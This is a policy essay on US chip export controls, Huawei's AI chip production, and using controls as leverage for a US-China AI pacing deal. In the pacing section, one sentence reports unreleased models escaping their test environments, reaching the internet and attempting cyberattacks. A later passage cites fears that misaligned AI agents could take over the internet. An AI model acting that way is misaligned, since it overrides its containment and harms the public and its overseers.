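American policy may threaten a coalition more than Chinese pressure does. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule was the closest any government has come to the offer in Chips for Peace. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It limited how many chips countries in the middle group could buy. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government in that group could double its limit, to as many as 100,000 advanced chips, by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before it was due to take effect.

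A later American draft would have sorted chip purchases worldwide by size, with a lighter process for orders below about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The government withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University. A country that had planned its data centres around either set of rules would have wasted its effort. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the reversal over Nvidia's H20 as an example of the risk smaller countries face when they depend on a superpower for AI.

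The decision to sell H200s to China did more direct damage. Since January 2026, an exporter has had to certify, among other conditions summarised by Mayer Brown (2026), that the computing capacity it ships to China is less than half of what it ships to American customers. That limit still allows large shipments to a country the coalition is supposed to be cutting off. Pablo Chavez, an analyst quoted by CEPA, described the message to partners as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets the H200 rule as a sign that Washington will trade strict exclusion for managed access.

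A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales while Nvidia makes them. O'Keefe's procedures for restraining powerful members are meant for this situation, but they would work only if the United States agreed to let its allies block an American sale. COCOM provides some precedent, because any member could veto an exception to the embargo. But such a veto could prevent an American president from trading chips for Chinese concessions.

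### Could China join a club built to exclude it?

Even if the coalition held together, China would have to trust it enough to join. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help shape the agreement from the beginning, to make it attractive to them. China would join last, after its rivals had written the standards and chosen the inspectors. It could also point to years of American writing about the purpose of allied controls, such as CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which recommended keeping China dependent on imported chips. Few Chinese officials would see a coalition with that history as a neutral host for inspections of their data centres.

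Defenders of the coalition reasonably reply that it is worth having even if China stays out for years. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation matters. They add that if strong controls and good security preserved the American lead, the United States could regulate frontier AI at home without an international agreement, at least in the short term. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now that Chinese models are only four to eight months behind American ones. Avellar and Grunewald argue more modestly that checking exported chips would let governments test methods they could later use to verify an agreement. The American export control agency would benefit from this practice, since it has a small budget and outdated technology.

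History suggests that an excluded country can join later, though sometimes through a different organization. COCOM's members never admitted the Soviet Union. They dissolved the group in 1994, and two years later Russia helped found its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new group was much weaker because members could no longer veto one another's sales. Russia also joined only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and an AI coalition can't count on a similar political change in China.

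The nuclear precedent is more useful. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test to coordinate their exports, but they left inspections to the IAEA, which already existed and had a much broader membership. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only in 2004. Chip suppliers could likewise coordinate export decisions in their own group and sell to any country that passed inspection by a separate body, in which China had a vote from the start. The United States would then have to accept that body's findings and sell chips to China if it passed, even when it would rather not.

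## How far China can supply its own AI chips

If foreign suppliers cut China off, China would have only the AI chips it already holds and those it can make. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei faces a different obstacle at each stage of production. Some may ease within a year or two, while others could last beyond 2030.

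### Design, fabrication and yield

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 4-bit precision, which developers use to run finished models cheaply, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects that gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027 and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, despite the faster roadmap it presented in September.

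SMIC fabricates most of Huawei's new chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chip. Because SMIC has no EUV machines, it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. This technique, called multipatterning, is slower and more expensive, and each extra pass increases the risk of ruining the chip. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser.

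Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially as a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, gets larger:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which may explain why Huawei made the dies in its AI chips smaller. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and 18% of dies that size would work. The 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and 35% of those would work. The 70% is an assumption, but at any defect density Huawei gets more usable silicon from smaller dies.

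Huawei's 910C is a poor guide to what SMIC can produce, because many of the chip's dies reportedly came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, so its production numbers will be better evidence of China's own ability to make AI chips.

### Memory, packaging and software

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM shortly before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. After that, Huawei will need smuggled memory or supplies from Chinese manufacturers, mainly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

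CXMT has started to make small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin regular production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, compares this with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would need about 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to go ahead at such low yields to China's memory shortage.

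Supply should still grow quickly. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Huawei has also designed around the shortage. One version of the 950, the 950PR, uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei intends this version for prefill, the stage at which a model reads the user's input, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. The other version, the 950DT, has faster memory and is intended for the stage at which the model writes its answer.

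Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one device, is a Chinese strength. Foreign chip companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades. Huawei now wants to stack computing dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to make up for the low transistor density of SMIC's process. American export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines it needs. Huawei used the technique in a phone chip this year and reports a 54% gain in density. But phone chips are smaller and run cooler than AI chips, and Huawei does not plan a stacked version of its Ascend AI chip until 2030. Nvidia's first stacked chip should arrive in 2028, on a much denser process.

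Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its existing system links 384, and one due at the end of 2026 will link 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Data crossing the larger system may have to pass through several shared connections, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

Software has been a serious weakness. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools, and Huawei's Ascend chips with the newer CANN. Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software in general as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, but *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Each description may be accurate for different users. DeepSeek has engineers who can write low-level code, and in September it released Ascend support for six programming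 tools. A smaller laboratory would have to rely on what Huawei and DeepSeek provide, though the code they publish keeps making this easier.

### A quarter of the chips, a twenty-fifth of the computing power

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output mainly from how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would be enough for. In the table below, the last column counts each 950 as 0.5 H100-equivalents and each 910C as 0.76. That column's sum is within 2% of Epoch AI's total.

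| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory, and only about 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The breakdown is less certain. Epoch AI inferred its smuggling estimate from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

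Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026. Huawei will make 25% as many, up from 18% in 2025, but its average chip is worth about 0.6 H100-equivalents, compared with about 3.9 for Nvidia's. Huawei's output therefore provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Including the other Chinese designers would add about a quarter to Huawei's figure, but a comparison between the two countries would also have to include Nvidia's American competitors.

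As with the H20, a figure in H100-equivalents can understate how well a chip runs finished models. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar (the rate at which a chip can read its memory). China is therefore probably closer to the United States in its capacity to run models than to train them. However, Huawei's weaker software leaves more of each chip's computing power unused.

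Huawei makes about 2,400 H100-equivalents a day, which is 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is far too little for China to win an AI race, but the chips made in a few days would be more than enough to exceed the training cap in the MIRI draft.

### Measuring Horinger from space

Production totals don't show how much computing power China can gather in one place, which matters for the largest training runs. Cottier studied satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The method has four steps:

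1. Find the buildings that hold AI chips. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so Cottier excluded a zone of similar buildings that had few cooling towers. Four buildings remained.
2. Estimate their power. The type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much electricity the computers inside can use. The four buildings could supply up to 286 megawatts to computers.
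3. Check that they are running. Water vapour above a cooling tower and signs of moving fans were among the clues that three of the four were in use.
4. Infer the chips. Cottier assumed that Huawei installed chips four months after selling them, and used its sales over time to work out which models would be in each building.

The estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of 3% to 12% if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Epoch AI's regularly updated entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

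Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, and the estimate would be too high if some racks were empty. Cottier thinks two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The 14 to 1 comparison understates China's overall position, because the American lead in total computing power is about 8 to 1. But it suggests that no Chinese company can yet match the largest American training runs at a single site.

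China has plenty of data centres to house more chips, so if it obtained many more, it could probably put them to use quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, though the Chinese figure includes data centres that do no AI work.

### Ascends in service

Chinese developers already use Huawei's Ascend chips to serve large numbers of people. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic and claimed its speed and cost were among the best in the world, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*.

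凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT, which show good performance. With an average input of about 98,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the median user waits 0.28 seconds for an answer to begin and then receives 138 tokens a second. Each chip can take in 930,000 tokens of input a second, but 97.2% of those come from a cache of earlier results, so the chip itself processes about 26,000 new tokens a second. The figures don't show how many Ascends DeepSeek has or what share of its users they serve.

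Training a new model on Ascend chips is harder, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks. DeepSeek tried it with its R2 model but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are "beginning to power training runs". Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but to accept the extra cost of domestic chips when they can't get Western ones.

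### Chinese lithography machines

China's best chance of getting past SMIC's limits would be an EUV machine of its own. A prototype exists but has made no chips, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use at least 250 watts, and a weak light source exposes too few wafers to be economical. An EUV machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and positioning.

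Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile. That would be a sensible negotiating tactic, so foreign governments should judge the programme by the wafers it produces rather than by its prototypes. Huawei also has reasons to exaggerate, yet its executive Richard Yu admitted in October that China still relies on DUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

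China is further along with DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five advanced machines and that a factory is testing them on a 28-nanometre process, several generations behind what Ascend chips need. James puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) describes a Financial Times investigation, according to which the most prominent Chinese machine uses lenses that Germany's Zeiss sells only to ASML. SMIC will therefore depend for years on the ASML machines it already has and on the people who repair them.

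### How quickly dependence could fade

Suppose Chinese chips meet 40% of China's demand, domestic output doubles every year, and demand grows by half each year. After *t* years, the domestic share would be 40% × (2/1.5)ᵗ, which is 53% after one year, 71% after two and 95% after three. China would no longer need foreign chips by early in the fourth year.

The 40% starting point is reasonable, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips provided about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies owned or rented at the end of 2025. The result depends mostly on the growth rates, and the published estimates and forecasts differ widely. The table keeps the 40% and changes only the yearly growth factors.

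| Measure of supply and demand | Supply growth | Demand growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.00 | 1.50 | 53% | 71% | 95% |
| Huawei's chip count, 2025–26; Nvidia's output, 2026–28 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Huawei's chip count; foreign computing power rented by China | 1.88 | 2.80 | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| Huawei's output if it has only Chinese HBM by 2028; Nvidia's output | 1.07 | 2.09 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
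| Huawei's output to 2030 if Chinese memory grows very fast; Nvidia's output | 2.03 | 2.09 | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Memory bandwidth of Ascends with Chinese HBM; Nvidia's bandwidth | 3.06 | 2.02 | 61% | 92% | Over 100% |

Nobody can observe Chinese demand directly, because buyers can't get all the chips they want. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which shows roughly how fast demand grows where customers can buy freely. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) relays a forecast that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign chips will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the November rule on remote access, so Chinese companies may rent far fewer. They would still need the computing power, and Chinese factories could not fill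 the gap soon.

In most of these cases, the domestic share falls because demand grows faster than Huawei's output, even when that output doubles every year. The exception is the bandwidth row, which is too optimistic because its 2026 baseline includes only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Including all of Huawei's 2026 chips would reduce the growth factor to about 1.6, and the share would fall. The row with a growth factor of 1.07 is too pessimistic because it assumes that by 2028 Huawei will have no smuggled HBM and make no chips with slower memory.

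The illustration would be most accurate if Chinese demand grew slowly, and a lack of money might slow it. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. If supply grew by a factor of 2.03 a year and demand by a factor of 1.5, domestic supply would meet 99% of demand in the third year. China could become self-sufficient in chips simply because its companies couldn't afford to build as much as their American rivals. Even then, it might badly want the last few foreign chips if its laboratories trained their best models on them.

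### Did the controls work or backfire?

Export controls caused most of the obstacles above. Huawei is short of HBM because the United States restricts HBM exports to China, and SMIC relies on multipatterning because it can't buy EUV machines. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. It estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and three million would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is less plausible, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI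 expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Critics reply that the controls are pushing China to build a chip industry that will make them useless. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) begins in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and Chinese technology companies learned that they could lose a supplier overnight. It argues that AI model developers, which used to be only customers, are now helping to build the domestic chip industry. According to Shan and Patel, DeepSeek gets chips it could not otherwise buy, and in return Huawei gets a leading laboratory's help in improving and proving its products. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI agrees that such cooperation could improve Huawei's Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest. The controls are not the only cause, however, since Hugging Face points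 out that China was working on its own chips for years before the AI boom.

Controls on finished chips and controls on what China needs to make them have different effects, though both sides tend to treat them as a single policy. As long as HBM supply limits Huawei's production, keeping Nvidia out of China can't lead Huawei to make many more chips. But it pushes Chinese developers to fix Huawei's software, which will make Ascends more attractive once memory is plentiful. Restrictions on HBM and chipmaking machines directly reduce Huawei's output, though they also guarantee customers for CXMT and China's lithography companies. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against the controls on finished chips. On present evidence, the controls will hold China back until at least 2028, and probably until 2030.

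Huawei's output in 2027 will be the first good test of whether China can supply its own AI chips, because the stockpile of foreign HBM should be gone by then. If output falls, it had depended on foreign memory. If it passes 2 million H100-equivalents and teardowns find only Chinese memory and SMIC dies, China is becoming self-sufficient much faster than Epoch AI expects. CXMT's yield should give an earlier indication, since a rise from 25% to 70% would nearly triple its usable memory without new machines. For training, the best evidence would be a leading model trained by a Chinese company entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, with enough published detail for outsiders to check the size of the run.

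None of this would show whether the controls had permanently changed what Chinese companies want to buy. Testing that would require offering them plenty of Nvidia chips and seeing whether they still ordered Ascends. According to Epoch AI, they currently choose Nvidia when they can get it.

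## Export controls as bargaining leverage

China will probably want more foreign computing power than it can get until at least 2028, and American companies design most of the chips it wants. Washington could use that need to bring China into a compute regime. But American plans often fail to distinguish three purposes of export controls: keeping the United States ahead, threatening China so that it signs, and giving Washington something to trade away in return for limits on AI.

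### Keeping, threatening and trading

The purposes differ in what Washington would do once it heard China's answer.

| Purpose | If China refuses limits on AI | If China accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead | Controls stay or tighten | Controls stay or tighten |
| Threaten | Controls tighten | Controls stay as they are |
| Trade away | Controls stay as they are | Controls loosen |

Export controls give China a reason to sign an agreement to limit AI computing power only if the controls depend on whether it signs. If Washington would keep the controls either way to preserve its lead, China gains nothing by signing. Washington can give China the strongest reason to sign by threatening to tighten the controls if it refuses and offering to loosen them if it accepts.

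Export controls give a government bargaining leverage if it can credibly threaten to tighten them or offer to loosen them. A government determined to keep its AI lead over China has trouble doing either. If it already denies China everything it can, it has no further restrictions to threaten. If it believes its lead protects the country from Chinese domination, loosening the controls would mean giving up that protection, so Beijing has good reason to doubt that it would ever loosen them.

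President Reagan valued the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space, too much to bargain it away. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine the programme to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

NATO had more success bargaining with missiles it was willing to give up. In December 1979 it announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived. They returned in 1985, and under the INF Treaty of 1987 both sides scrapped their missiles of this type. Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered at least as much as NATO's threat. The process still took eight years, and Washington may have as little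 as two before Chinese chip factories start to catch up with demand.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib made the clearest case for using export controls as a threat in an October 2026 essay for Lawfare. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for pacing AI, which means slowing the most advanced work enough for safety research to keep up, without stopping it. They did so after unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib asked how to get China to pace its AI development too.

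The essay subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing" assumes that China will refuse any deal to slow AI development that it expects to keep it permanently behind the United States. It argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to throttle China's AI progress, and use that threat to encourage a mutual deal.

At present, China might win the AI race if it rejects a deal to limit computing power. If Washington could credibly threaten to cut off most of China's foreign computing power, China would probably come second without a deal, so it would give up less by accepting one.

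Export controls can work as bargaining leverage only if the proposed deal is mutual. If the deal kept China in second place, China would be behind whether or not it signed, and it might prefer not to sign. Goldstein and Salib's premise therefore supports offering fairer terms as much as it supports making a stronger threat.

In their earlier *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib put more weight on cooperation, arguing that international collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek and called for stronger export controls. Goldstein and Salib's earlier and later positions are compatible, because a deal can be best for both countries and still require a threat if one of them is too confident of winning.

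### Amodei's two requests

Amodei's September 2026 essay sets out three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

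In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). In November, he praised a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents but again asked Washington to keep its export controls.

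This puts Amodei's controls in the top row of the table, since they would stay in place whether or not China accepted limits. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) defends that position well, arguing that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

If the United States leads by six months and works at half speed for a year, it makes six months of progress while China makes twelve, and it loses its lead. If export controls also halve China's speed, the United States keeps its lead. Controls used this way substitute for China's consent, and Amodei's first two steps don't require China to agree.

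Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking that cooperation while trying to widen the American lead, and China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony". Xiang's objection is fair, and the timing strengthens it. Three to five years from September 2026 is 2029 to 2031, when China may depend much less on foreign chips. If Washington uses export controls to extend its lead until then, it might have little left to offer China in a negotiation.

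### When China would accept a deal

To illustrate what a threat has to achieve, suppose China values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and a deal at 50.

- China thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, more than the deal, so it refuses.
- Controls cut its chance to 30%. Racing is now worth 30, so it accepts.
- China expects the United States to use the deal against it, and therefore values the deal at 25. Racing is still worth 30, so it refuses again.

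The last case is realistic. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

China also has to guess whether the United States would carry out its threat and whether it would keep its promise. Let *c* be the chance that the United States tightens its controls if China refuses, and *q* the chance that it keeps the deal if China accepts. If a broken deal is worth nothing to China, China accepts when 50*q* is greater than 60 − 30*c*.

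| Chance that the US keeps the deal | Value of the deal to China | Chance that the US carries out its threat must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 33% |
| 90% | 45 | 50% |
| 80% | 40 | 67% |
| 70% | 35 | 83% |
| 60% | 30 | Even certainty is not enough |

A reputation for changing course therefore makes the threat less believable. It also makes the deal worth less to China, which would then need to face a more believable threat before signing.

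In this example, if one of the two countries must win, cutting China's chance from 60% to 30% raises America's from 40% to 70%. A deal worth 50 to each would then be better than racing for China but worse for the United States, which could expect 70 from racing. Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that a US government able to slow China's progress would settle for a deal.

The danger of the race itself can solve this problem. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the example, that depends on how likely both governments think it is that racing would end in a catastrophe worth 0 to each:

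- Without tighter controls, China prefers an equal deal once the risk passes 17%, because 60 × 0.83 is about 50. The United States, with a 40% chance of winning, already prefers it.
- With tighter controls, China accepts at any risk, but the United States prefers racing until the risk passes 29%.
- With tighter controls and a deal worth 65 to the United States and 35 to China, both prefer the deal once the risk passes 7%.

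In this example, throttling therefore makes an equal deal harder to reach and an unequal one easier. Fear of catastrophe gives both countries a reason to make a deal, but throttling mainly improves the terms the United States can demand. This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib, who want a mutual deal, because their strategy would give Washington a stronger reason to ask for a lopsided one. To reach a mutual deal, a president who used their strategy would have to accept less than the United States could get with the threat.

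### What Washington did with the H20 and H200

American policy on chip exports to China has changed too often for American threats or promises to be very believable. The government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself about three months later. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as an attempt to return to the pre-October 2022 approach of keeping China dependent on American technology, even though Beijing was now determined to become self-reliant.

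In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) calls the deal's logic highly questionable, because successive governments had justified the controls mainly on national security grounds. The payment does not reduce any security risk the chips pose. The risk-analysis company RANE (2025) predicted that Trump's willingness to ease controls would embolden Beijing to seek further concessions through both offers and threats.

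The H200 decision followed in December. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the former official Chris McGuire called it "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy", while Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council, warned that exporting such hardware might decide the AI race. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Washington got little in return for chips that China didn't want. The announced terms gave the US government a quarter of the proceeds but included no limit on Chinese AI.

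Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that this kind of deal-making has replaced strategy, with the administration "auctioning access to the highest bidder". A more hopeful interpretation is that these sales at least show Beijing that an American president will loosen controls if offered enough in return, which a policy of permanent denial would not. However, Washington has never asked for a limit on AI in exchange.

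Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, enough to more than double the country's estimated stock of AI computing power, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Beijing was less keen, and had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July, though more buyers had American licences.

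The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and similar products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, that would be about 77,000 chips, which is less than 4% of the reported orders and about a month of Huawei's production.

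In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these AI chip shipments to China but did not explain why. Betz notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. An offer of more H200s has little bargaining value if Beijing blocked the sales, but it could still be valuable if Washington or Nvidia stopped them.

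China still had a use for American computing power despite Beijing's reluctance to import chips. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents in other countries. The arrangement with ByteDance and Tencent would likewise let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad while keeping most of the domestic market for Huawei. Washington therefore had more to gain by restricting rentals than by offering more exports.

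### The remote-access rule

The United States began to restrict those rentals on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

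Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together.

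The threshold is low enough that the rule can slow China's best developers as they train leading models, but too high to hold them to MIRI's cap. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, they could "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those countries can qualify for an exemption.

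Early evidence suggests that losing this access would hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access. If every Chinese developer slowed that much while American ones kept their pace, a six-month gap would grow to a year within twelve months. But Moonshot is a start-up that may depend on rented chips more than Alibaba or ByteDance does, and it has reason to exaggerate if it wants help from Beijing.

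Rhodium Group modelled how much American policy could change the gap between all the AI computing power installed in the United States and all that is available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad. In one scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200s.

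| | US lead if Washington trades | US lead if Washington enforces controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 1.7 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 3.4 times |
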